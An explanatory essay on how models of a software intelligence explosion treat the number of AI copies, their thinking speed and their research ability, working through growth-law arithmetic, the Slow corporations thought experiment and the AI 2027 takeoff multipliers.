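# Numbers of AI Copies, Thinking Speed and Superhuman Ability in Models of a Software Intelligence Explosion

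## How automated researchers enter a model of AI progress

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the amount of computer hardware stays roughly fixed. Software here means everything other than hardware that improves AI: algorithms, data, training methods, and scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through long tasks). The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

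Good did not separate software from hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more chips. They expect the software feedback loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual, and to run fastest. Its main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months, whereas building a new chip factory takes years.

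In the software loop, better software gives an AI company more and better research labour from the same chips. That labour finds further software improvements, which yield still more labour. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Handing research over to AI would give progress a one-off jump in speed in any case. Whether progress then keeps getting faster depends on whether this feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

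### Copies, speed and ability

Automated researchers would differ from human ones in three ways. A company can run many copies of one trained model at the same time. Each copy can also have a high serial speed, meaning that it quickly completes steps that must happen in order. Serial speed has two measures that are easy to confuse. Thinking speed is how fast the AI reasons relative to a human. Task-completion speed is how quickly it finishes a whole task, including any wait for code to run or an experiment to end. Finally, a copy can be better at research than any person, for instance at choosing which experiment to run.

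The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The chapter guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises his three forms. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parallel parts. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it isn't necessarily faster.

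### The growth law

Most models of the loop borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), give the idea in its simplest form: economic growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers, with productivity falling and the number rising. The economist Charles Jones had published a more exact version in 1995, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion. For software it reads:

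dS/dt = θ × E^λ × S^(1−β)

- S is the level of software, and dS/dt is the rate at which it improves.
- E is research effort at a given moment.
- λ, the parallelization exponent, measures how well researchers work side by side. Multiplying parallel effort by N multiplies useful effort by N^λ. With λ at 0.6, thirty times as many researchers do about 7.7 times as much useful work, because they duplicate each other's results and wait for each other.
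- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.
- θ is a constant that sets the time scale.

Dividing both sides of the equation by S makes the exponent 1−β easier to interpret, because it gives software's proportional growth rate, θ × E^λ × S^(−β). If β is 0, a staff of fixed size improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the percentage improvement from the same staff halves each time software doubles.

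So far E could be human. To close the loop, suppose that AI does all the research and that effort is proportional to the level of software, E = kS. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, secure this by the way they count. Software has doubled, in their units, when the same compute can run twice as many copies, or when a gain in speed or ability is worth as much to AI research as twice as many copies. Substituting kS for E gives:

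growth rate of S = θ × k^λ × S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate of S rises as S rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, and if the two are equal, software grows exponentially. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden also count compute for experiments as a separate, fixed input, which lowers the effective exponent on labour and makes the condition for acceleration harder to meet.

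Modellers usually state the condition for accelerating progress as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software R&D. This ratio is convenient because they can estimate it from historical data. When effort has grown exponentially for long enough, the growth law implies that S^β rises in proportion to E^λ, so S rises in proportion to E^r. Software then doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research input, and r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

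### A path that accelerates and a path that slows

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the two cases with a toy model. It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. The same hardware can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. Each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last in the slowing case, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating case. The fourth row below extends Eth and Davidson's figures by the same rule.

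| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, slowing path | Months | Papers needed, accelerating path | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

Research gets harder on both paths. The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if the work needed less than doubles. In this toy model, two researchers do twice the work of one, which means λ is 1, and r is about 0.63 on the slowing path and 1.7 on the accelerating path. On the accelerating path, each step takes less time than the last and the total approaches eight months, so the arithmetic gives infinite progress eight months after the start. Real software has some upper limit, and r would fall as software approached it.

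Progress can be fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson assume a first doubling time of one month and an r of 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the yearly pace of frontier AI progress in early 2025, which also drew on more and better hardware. If r were 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

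The value of r is hard to estimate. Eth and Davidson report Erdil and colleagues' central estimates for several fields: 1.4 for the training efficiency of image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses data, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, but its 5th to 95th percentile range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values below and above 1 and so allows both outcomes. A cruder calculation for algorithms in general divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. This gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn against relying on it.

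The weakness is mostly in how research effort is measured. For image recognition, the measure was the number of people publishing on the subject, which misses changes in their quality and growth in the compute available to them. Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure of research input predicted progress significantly better than ignoring research input. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration, leaving aside regulation and other ways people might slow it. The historical data hardly support a firmer estimate.

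### Why there could be so many copies

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A training run passes trillions of words through the model within a few months, while a running copy may produce ten words a second. A run that processes ten trillion words in a hundred days, for example, averages about 1.2 million words a second. Learning from a word takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one, so the same chips could afterwards generate about 3.5 million words a second, enough to run about 350,000 copies.

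Eth and Davidson arrived at the same order of magnitude. They estimated that the hardware needed to train a frontier model of early 2025 could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each at about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years, because models were getting larger. Developers train larger models on more data, so a model ten times as large may take a hundred times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run. Its training hardware can therefore run ten times as many copies.

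They then turn to ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), meaning AI that can do every task in AI research. They argue that by the time ASARA exists, its total output would likely equal that of millions of top human researchers, and that a large part of this output could go into AI software. By comparison, when they wrote, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide were doing some kind of AI software research, most of them far from the frontier.

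Treating copies as researchers requires some strong assumptions, including that the developer uses efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones, and that each copy does as much in a second as a top researcher does. Eth and Davidson doubt that the second would hold at first. Early ASARA might think for thousands of seconds to produce what a human expert produces in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. They argue that efficiency gains would soon reduce the compute needed to match an expert, and that an AI which only just matches people on the hardest research tasks would already be well ahead of them on many others. They seem right about the direction, but the initial number of effective researchers is still uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more.

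They also assume that the training hardware is free for other work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a company which gives its training chips to automated researchers has nowhere to train the next model. It suggests, as a very rough guess, that a lab would use 60% of its compute for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments, and that automated researchers would have to compete with the experiments for chips. That would reduce the number of copies, but if all the hardware could run several million, a tenth of it could still run several hundred thousand.

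Other methods give broadly similar estimates. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* divides the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a human worker processes in reading, thinking and writing. This gives about 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks that AI can already do, so the estimate measures capacity and is of little use for counting automated researchers. Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company has 10^21 operations per second for running ASARA and assume that the human brain performs about 10^15, which gives a million human-equivalents. Their result is more a consistency check than independent evidence, because they chose the assumption that AI matches the brain per unit of computation to fit their definition of ASARA.

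### Dividing a fixed budget

A million human-equivalents need not mean a million copies. The computation available for running models sets a limit on a product:

number of copies × thinking speed × computation per word

A company can raise any one of these only by lowering another, unless it finds better software or takes chips from other uses. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company with 1,000 human researchers, so their million human-equivalents come to 1,000 per researcher. They model this as about 30 copies per researcher, each thinking about 30 times as fast as a human. The same compute could in principle run 1,000 copies per researcher at human speed, or ten at 100 times human speed. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company at the end of 2027 instead uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. Producing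 words at the same total rate would take 50 million copies at human speed.

Copies and thinking speed do not trade off quite one for one. Chips generate words most cheaply when they serve many copies at once, so making each copy faster usually raises the cost per word. But λ discounts extra copies. When Davidson and Houlden estimate the first jump in research speed from ASARA, they apply λ to the number of copies but not to their thinking speed, so a thirtyfold gain in thinking speed counts for more than thirty times as many copies. On that assumption, a company should buy speed as long as the cost per word stays reasonable.

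Ability enters the model through the third term, computation per word. A larger model is usually more capable but needs more computation for each word. If a company switches to a model that needs ten times as much, it can run only a tenth as many copies on the same hardware, or the same number at a tenth of the speed. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers involves a similar trade-off, because it uses more words on each task. There is no agreed rate at which better judgement substitutes for more copies. One excellent research idea may be worth more than a thousand ordinary ones, but a thousand ordinary researchers may also have been able to reach it just as quickly.

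Experiment compute is the chip time that researchers use to test ideas, mostly by training and evaluating trial models. If AI multiplies research labour by 900 and experiment compute stays the same, each hour of labour has a nine-hundredth as much chip time for testing ideas. Inference Magazine argues that a lab should run no automated researchers unless their ideas beat the best human ones. That conclusion follows only if experiments are already the only scarce input.

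## The slow company thought experiment and the value of serial speed

No company is known to have multiplied its research labour by hundreds while its stock of chips stayed the same, so nobody has measured how much this would speed up progress. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) guess how much worse an AI company would do with far less labour, and infer how much better it would do with far more. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of the essay, with help from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027.

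### Three companies with the same compute

The essay compares three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a frontier AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has the same total compute but much less time, fewer people and no exceptional researchers. At AutomatedCorp, AI does all the research.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
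| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a frontier AI company | Like a current frontier company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, used here as a unit of compute. AutomatedCorp's 50 years are actually one calendar year, in which its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. The company has 10 million H100s, but in one year they do only as much computing as 200,000 would do in 50 years. SlowCorp's staff, by contrast, work so slowly that they do about a week's work in a year, while its chips run at their usual speed.

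Greenblatt and Lifland assume that software has improved enough for ten H100s to run one of AutomatedCorp's researchers at full speed. All 200,000 researchers then use 2 million chips, a fifth of the total, which leaves 8 million for experiments and training. The speed and number of copies are essentially AI 2027's estimates for the point when superhuman AI researchers arrive, and Greenblatt's estimates are similar.

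Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp speeds up progress at least tenfold. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp again multiplies serial time by 50, but it multiplies headcount by 50 instead of 5 and also improves the staff. This step should therefore speed up progress at least tenfold too, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would barely outpace NormalCorp would need to explain why the two steps have such different effects.

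Greenblatt considers this one of the main disagreements about a software intelligence explosion. If AutomatedCorp's progress multiplier is above 20 and the company goes ahead at full speed, he finds it hard to see how the next year could bring less than three ordinary years of overall AI progress. The gap between 20 and three allows for improvements becoming harder to find and for the part of ordinary progress that comes from new hardware.

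### Why speed is worth more than headcount

Suppose a researcher tests a new training method in six experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before. Each experiment takes two days to design and code and one day to run, so the project takes 18 days. Fifty researchers working at human speed can't finish much sooner, because nobody can design the second experiment until the first has ended. They could run fifty such projects side by side, but that only helps if there are fifty projects worth doing. One researcher who thinks and codes fifty times as fast designs and codes each experiment in about an hour and finishes the project in a little over six days.

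A large team could save some time by preparing every possible sequence of experiments in advance. If each result points to one of three possible follow-ups, that requires 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 experiments instead of six. Fifty people would need about two weeks to design them all, so they would finish only two or three days early and would use 60 times as much compute.

A fast worker can also do work that suits a large team. A worker at 50 times human speed can finish fifty unrelated tasks one after another in the time fifty people would take to do them side by side. For this reason, modellers usually discount extra copies more heavily than extra speed. When a reader objected that a thousand research groups might rediscover the same few insights, Greenblatt replied that even if λ is 0.4, about the harshest value he has heard of, 50 times as many workers are equivalent to roughly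 a fivefold gain in speed, and AutomatedCorp also has a fiftyfold gain in speed.

However, a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments, and the six in the example take six days to run. The economist Philip Trammell uses such chains of dependent experiments to derive a formal limit on how many researchers can be useful. The value of speed therefore depends on whether AI research consists mostly of long chains or of many short, independent branches. One reader suggested modelling it as a tree of dependent tasks, but Greenblatt expected to learn more from how far AI companies already divide up their research.

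### Does the argument work in both directions?

The six-experiment example also shows how someone could, without contradiction, expect disaster at SlowCorp and only a modest gain at AutomatedCorp. Suppose each research cycle at NormalCorp is divided between thinking and running experiments, and only thinking speed changes.

| Share of the cycle spent thinking | Length of cycle if thinking is 50 times slower | Gain in speed if thinking is 50 times faster |
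|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 times as long | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 25.5 times as long | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 45.1 times as long | 8.5 times |
| 99% | 49.5 times as long | 34 times |

Slowing down thinking always hurts progress more than speeding it up by the same factor helps, and the two effects are close in size only when thinking takes up nearly the whole cycle. So a large loss at SlowCorp implies a large gain at AutomatedCorp only if experiments are not already close to being the limit on progress.

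Greenblatt and Lifland defend this premise by imagining aliens who have about as much compute as humans but whose researchers are 50 times slower and no better than our median. For these aliens, automating research would be much like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. They could wrongly conclude that faster labour would hardly help, using the same arguments as human sceptics. Greenblatt and Lifland conclude that people should expect a similar gain from automating their own research, unless they have specific evidence that their position is different.

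This is a good reply to a sceptic who relies only on general principles, but Greenblatt and Lifland accept that real experiments could show where human research stands. In the simple model above, it would be enough to measure the share of the research cycle spent thinking. If thinking takes half of the human cycle, it takes 98% of the aliens' cycle, so the aliens, unlike humans, have good reason to expect a large gain. Real research is more flexible than the model, and fast researchers could choose shorter experiments, plan them more carefully and catch errors before using any chips, so the last column of the table probably understates their advantage.

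An economic argument also supports asymmetry. A company should divide its budget so that an extra dollar produces roughly the same progress whether it is spent on staff or chips. In the essay's comparison, a farm that lost 99% of its water would lose much of its wheat, but a hundred times as much water on the same land would add little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is so finely balanced. The compute used for research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition network, and 2025. They take this as evidence that neither input becomes useless when the ratio between them changes. Companies also can't buy employees who think much faster, so they did not choose the present speed of research labour.

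The essay makes some allowance for diminishing returns by giving SlowCorp only 5 times fewer staff than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp 50 times more. This amounts to a λ of 0.7 for the smaller workforce and 0.3 for the larger one, so useful parallel labour changes by a factor of about three in each case. With the fiftyfold gain in speed, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much useful labour as NormalCorp, before counting its better staff. A guess of 20 therefore assumes that most of this labour brings no matching increase in progress.

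Other differences remain. People can't settle into much work in a week, and Greenblatt admits that this hurts SlowCorp more than going from one year to fifty would help AutomatedCorp, so he suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks. The changes in staff quality don't match either, because SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp mostly raises everyone else to the level of the best. If a few people produce most of the important ideas, SlowCorp loses more than AutomatedCorp gains.

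### What readers objected to

A commenter on *Slow corporations* raised a more serious problem. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and nobody has designed research methods for such a ratio. Compute did grow by seven orders of magnitude, but gradually, and methods adapted along the way. The commenter argued that if researchers had always been this slow and this few, large training runs would be far more parallel and would finish in a day, and software would do much of the tuning that people now do by hand. A SlowCorp from that world would do much better than one placed in today's industry, though nobody knows how much better.

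This weakens the figure of ten considerably. Some of SlowCorp's loss comes from having little labour, and some from using methods that don't suit it. AutomatedCorp reverses only the shortage of labour. The true split is unknown, but if the two causes contribute equally, each accounts for a factor of about three, and only the factor from labour carries over to AutomatedCorp as a minimum.

Training time causes a similar difficulty. A normal large training run takes longer than SlowCorp's week, and 50 times as many chips would not make it 50 times as fast, because the chips have to keep exchanging data. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this problem, for instance by imagining that SlowCorp has 10 million chips that are each 50 times as fast. One commenter couldn't ignore it and proposed a different comparison, in which the companies keep their original staff numbers and quality but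 each has 200,000 H100s for 50 years. SlowCorp is then short of working hours instead of calendar time, because its staff work only four hours a year. The commenter expected this SlowCorp to do much better than the original, though still far worse than AutomatedCorp.

AutomatedCorp faces the same problem. At 50 times human speed, a three-month training run takes up more than twelve years of working time, so automated researchers would have a strong incentive to use smaller and shorter runs. Another commenter pictured the automated researchers as a larger team with more time to think between experiments, and suspected that extra thought about an experiment's design soon stops helping.

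Another objection is that the largest training runs grew along with total compute, so the number of experiments near that size that a company can afford may have changed very little. If that number limits progress, the growth of seven orders of magnitude in compute does not show that labour and compute can vary widely without one holding back the other. Greenblatt replied that this would mean researchers could learn very little about large models from small experiments, which he found somewhat implausible. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Another reader noted that many ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale, and guessed that developers test new training methods within a factor of 100 of the final compute.

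Greenblatt answered that earlier discoveries such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, are still in use at far larger scales. He also suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a training run of about 10^25 operations instead of one a thousand times larger, which would let it do many experiments close to full size. He estimated that this would sacrifice a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress, and the commenter agreed that the strategy was plausible. With a progress multiplier of 20, the company would make up four years in less than three months, but that calculation assumes the disputed multiplier is correct.

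### How fast current models think

Greenblatt's figure of 50 times human speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some benefit from better coordination, so the AI needs to work at most about 17 times as fast as a person during working hours. AI 2027's takeoff forecast assumes 30 times human speed.

AI 2027's rate of ten words a second for a person is convenient for comparing these figures with real systems. The rate is more a convention than a measurement, since people speak only two or three words a second and much of their thinking may not involve words. Counting each token as a word also makes models look somewhat faster than they are, because tokens are slightly shorter than words on average.

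By this measure, ordinary services in 2026 run at about four or five times human speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode about 2.5 times as fast. Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an Ultrafast mode on Nvidia chips that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as its standard mode. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), puts the model's top speed at 300 tokens a second.

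Models run faster on specialised chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on chips made by Cerebras. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, also on Cerebras chips. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that this was 23 times the speed of the median provider.

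| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | about 38 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to 300 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast on Cerebras | up to 750 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 98 |

The standard speed for Astra and the fast speed for Opus follow from the ratios above. Strong models can therefore already think 30 or even 50 times as fast as humans, but running every copy that fast would be expensive.

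### What speed costs

A model produces tokens one after another, and for each one the hardware has to move the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory to the processors. One pass through the weights can serve many copies at once. With fewer copies in the batch, each copy runs faster, but each token costs more because fewer tokens share the cost of the pass. Adding ordinary chips increases speed only up to a point, because chips that share a model have to synchronise after every layer, and eventually this takes more time than the extra chips save (Cerebras, 2026). Cerebras instead makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer and puts the memory beside the processors.

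AI 2027 estimates the trade-off between number of copies and speed for a ten-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 projected 2027 inference chips. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output by a factor of about 15.

Current prices show a similar trade-off. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast costs six times as much per token as the standard service. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that in February 2026 Anthropic also charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same speedup for that newer model at twice the normal price.

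These prices give a rough rule for choosing between speed and copies. If a service is s times as fast and costs p times as much per token, one fast copy costs as much to run as s × p standard copies. Those copies do (s × p)^λ times as much useful work as one, so the fast copy is the better purchase if:

λ < ln(s) / ln(s × p)

In February, one fast copy of Opus 4.6 cost as much as 15 standard copies, and speed was worth buying only if λ was below 0.34. A fast copy of Fable 5.2 costs as much as five standard copies, and the threshold is 0.57. A fast copy of Astra Ultrafast costs as much as 48, and the threshold is 0.54. AI 2027's two arrangements imply a threshold of 0.56. If λ is 0.6, buying extra copies is still slightly better than buying speed, but if λ is 0.3, which Greenblatt and Lifland use for very large workforces, speed is clearly better. The true thresholds could differ because prices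 also reflect profit margins and shortages, and the rule ignores time spent waiting for experiments.

Software improvements can lower the cost of running AI at high speed without new chips. Harris reports that OpenAI used its internal models to optimise the software that runs Astra Ultrafast. AI is therefore already contributing to its own serial speed.

### Why faster thinking doesn't finish tasks equally fast

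Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol on its chips with the same model on OpenAI's standard service. The model generated tokens up to 14 times as fast on Cerebras chips, but completed a sample of professional tasks, including legal and financial work, only 5.6 times as fast. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic knowledge, it was 6.9 times as fast. Cerebras has an interest in these results, but they still show a large gap between thinking speed and task-completion speed. If tokens were generated 14 times as fast throughout the professional tasks, about 12% of the original time was spent on something other than generating tokens, so even instant thinking would have made the tasks less than nine times as fast.

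AI research involves much more waiting than office work. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. The company expects its fast service to allow several rounds in a working day instead, which would be a substantial gain but well short of fourteen.

How quickly a model solves a problem also depends on how many tokens it needs. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so at the same token speed it would finish thinking in a third of the time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives simulated times of about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for Sol, and Astra scored higher. The human multiples in the table assume that a model needs about as many words as a person to solve a problem. A model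 that runs at 30 times human speed but needs ten times as many words would solve the problem only three times as fast as a person.

Once thinking is fast enough, experiments take up nearly all of a project's time. In the six-experiment project, a researcher thinking at 30 times human speed would finish in 6.4 days, and one thinking at 75 times human speed would finish in just under 6.2. Halving the length of each experiment would save three days.

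## The AI 2027 takeoff forecast: a separate multiplier for each factor

A takeoff forecast has to estimate how much waiting for experiments reduces the gain from faster thinking. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives separate numbers for the speed, number and ability of automated researchers, then multiplies them. It accompanies AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo is the scenario's lead author.

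### Human years divided by a multiplier

The forecast assumes that OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and gets no more training compute after that. For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long OpenBrain's human researchers would take to reach it without the new AI. They also estimate the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with the AI's help.

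Lifland gives a simplified example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview. If people would need three years for a step and the AI makes progress five times as fast, the step takes three fifths of a year. He says this division is valid because both numbers describe research at the same stage. The estimate of human-only years already includes the effect of improvements becoming harder to find, so the multiplier doesn't need to include it.

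| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All coding for AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, far better than the best human | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 |

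The AI 2027 takeoff forecast defines "far better" using the gap between the best human researcher and the company's median researcher. The SIAR's lead over the best researcher is twice that gap, and because gaps are measured in multiples, doubling one means squaring the multiple. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the SIAR's work is worth nine times the best researcher's. The definition of ASI is similar, but it covers every profession and compares the best person with the median of the whole field.

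The milestones also require that the company be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure speed by the time taken to complete a task, excluding time spent waiting for experiments. An agent could reach the required speed by thinking faster, by needing fewer steps or by having several copies of the model share a task.

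Kokotajlo and Lifland project that 5% of OpenBrain's compute would run 200,000 copies of the SAR, each at about 400 tokens a second. They treat this as 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed, so each agent uses four copies. At the usual figure of ten words a second for human thought, each copy thinks 40 times as fast as a person, and four copies together produce 160 times as many words. The conversion therefore allows the AI a little over five words for every word a person would need. AI 2027's compute forecast instead gives 500,000 copies at 360 tokens a second for the quarter in which the SAR arrives.

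In the *AI 2027* scenario itself, 200,000 copies are at work as early as March 2027, but they can do only the coding and speed up algorithmic progress just fourfold. The requirements of 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed stay the same at later milestones, so the rise in the multiplier from 5 to 2,000 comes from ability.

### Why superhuman coding gives only a factor of five

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold. People would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next, so research as a whole would speed up far less.

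Part of the gain would come from allocating the company's chips differently. Suppose a team normally has a fifth of the company's compute. If the team got all the compute, it might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often be idle while people wrote code. With nearly instant coding, it could go about five times as fast, so the company could give all its compute to its most promising project for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this flexibility speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

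The AI 2027 takeoff forecast also includes a factor of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, another of 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and one of 1.1 to 1.5 for experiments that test more things at once. A factor of 0.8 to 1 allows for mistakes that identical copies would all make. The combined multiplier is 5.8, which the forecast lowers to 5. None of these factors comes from a measurement.

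### Rebuilding the 25-fold multiplier

For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with OpenBrain's human staff and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone finishes tasks 30 times as fast | 7 | Poll of six people, adjusted and extrapolated |
| 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | Brainstorming about uses for extra labour |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | Survey of eight people |
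| Workers are much more alike | 0.25 to 0.95 | Guess |
| All changes together | 26 (8 to 139) | Simulation |

**Speed.** A researcher who works 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth of the usual compute for each hour of work. To estimate how much this slows research, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from an informal Slack poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, with a range of 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% because they thought research at frontier companies depends more on compute. They extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22%. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they rounded to 7.

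There is a small arithmetic error in this extrapolation. Their formula is a constant power law, in which every tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of the speed. A thirtyfold cut then leaves:

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.48 ≈ 0.26

The correct result is 26%, which raises the speed multiplier to 7.8 and the overall multiplier from 26 to about 29. Replacing the poll's median of 60% with 40% matters much more, since the same formula gives a speed multiplier of 14 with 60%. The poll's lowest and highest answers give speed multipliers of about 3 and 30.

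A constant power law may also be the wrong shape. In the same poll, the median respondent expected to go only 1.18 times as fast with ten times as much compute. Under a constant power law, if a tenfold cut leaves 60% of the speed, a tenfold increase would multiply speed by 1.67. The respondents seem to think that compute matters more when it is scarce, in which case a cut to a thirtieth would reduce speed more than the formula implies. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median expected speedup from ten times as much compute was between 1.2 and 2 times.

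The two forecasters disagree about whether the speed multiplier should account for AI not sleeping. Lifland would raise it to about 10. Kokotajlo prefers 7, because working around the clock is less valuable than thinking faster and because he doesn't want to extrapolate the poll any further.

**Copies.** The factor of 3 for thirty times as many workers does not come from a survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that compute for experiments is already the main limit and consider how else the extra workers could help. They could watch every experiment and stop it once another looked more valuable, check each design for confounding factors, analyse results more thoroughly, and pursue theory and other work that needs few chips. A factor of 3 corresponds to a λ of about 0.32, close to the 0.3 that Greenblatt and Lifland use for AutomatedCorp. The multiplier for thirty times the speed is more than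 twice as large as the one for thirty times the workers.

**Quality.** Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company. In one, everyone was as good as the best employee, and in the other, everyone was as good as the median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4 times. Because a real company already has some excellent researchers, they place it halfway between the two on a multiplicative scale and take the square root of 6.25, which gives a multiplier of 2.5.

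**Lost diversity.** People who work together can catch each other's mistakes because they have different blind spots, while copies of one model may all miss the same thing. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that losing this diversity multiplies progress by between roughly 0.25 and 0.95. The geometric mean of that range is about 0.49. At that value, the penalty removes most of the 2.5-fold gain from quality, so replacing a varied staff with copies of its best member multiplies progress by only about 1.2 (2.5 × 0.49).

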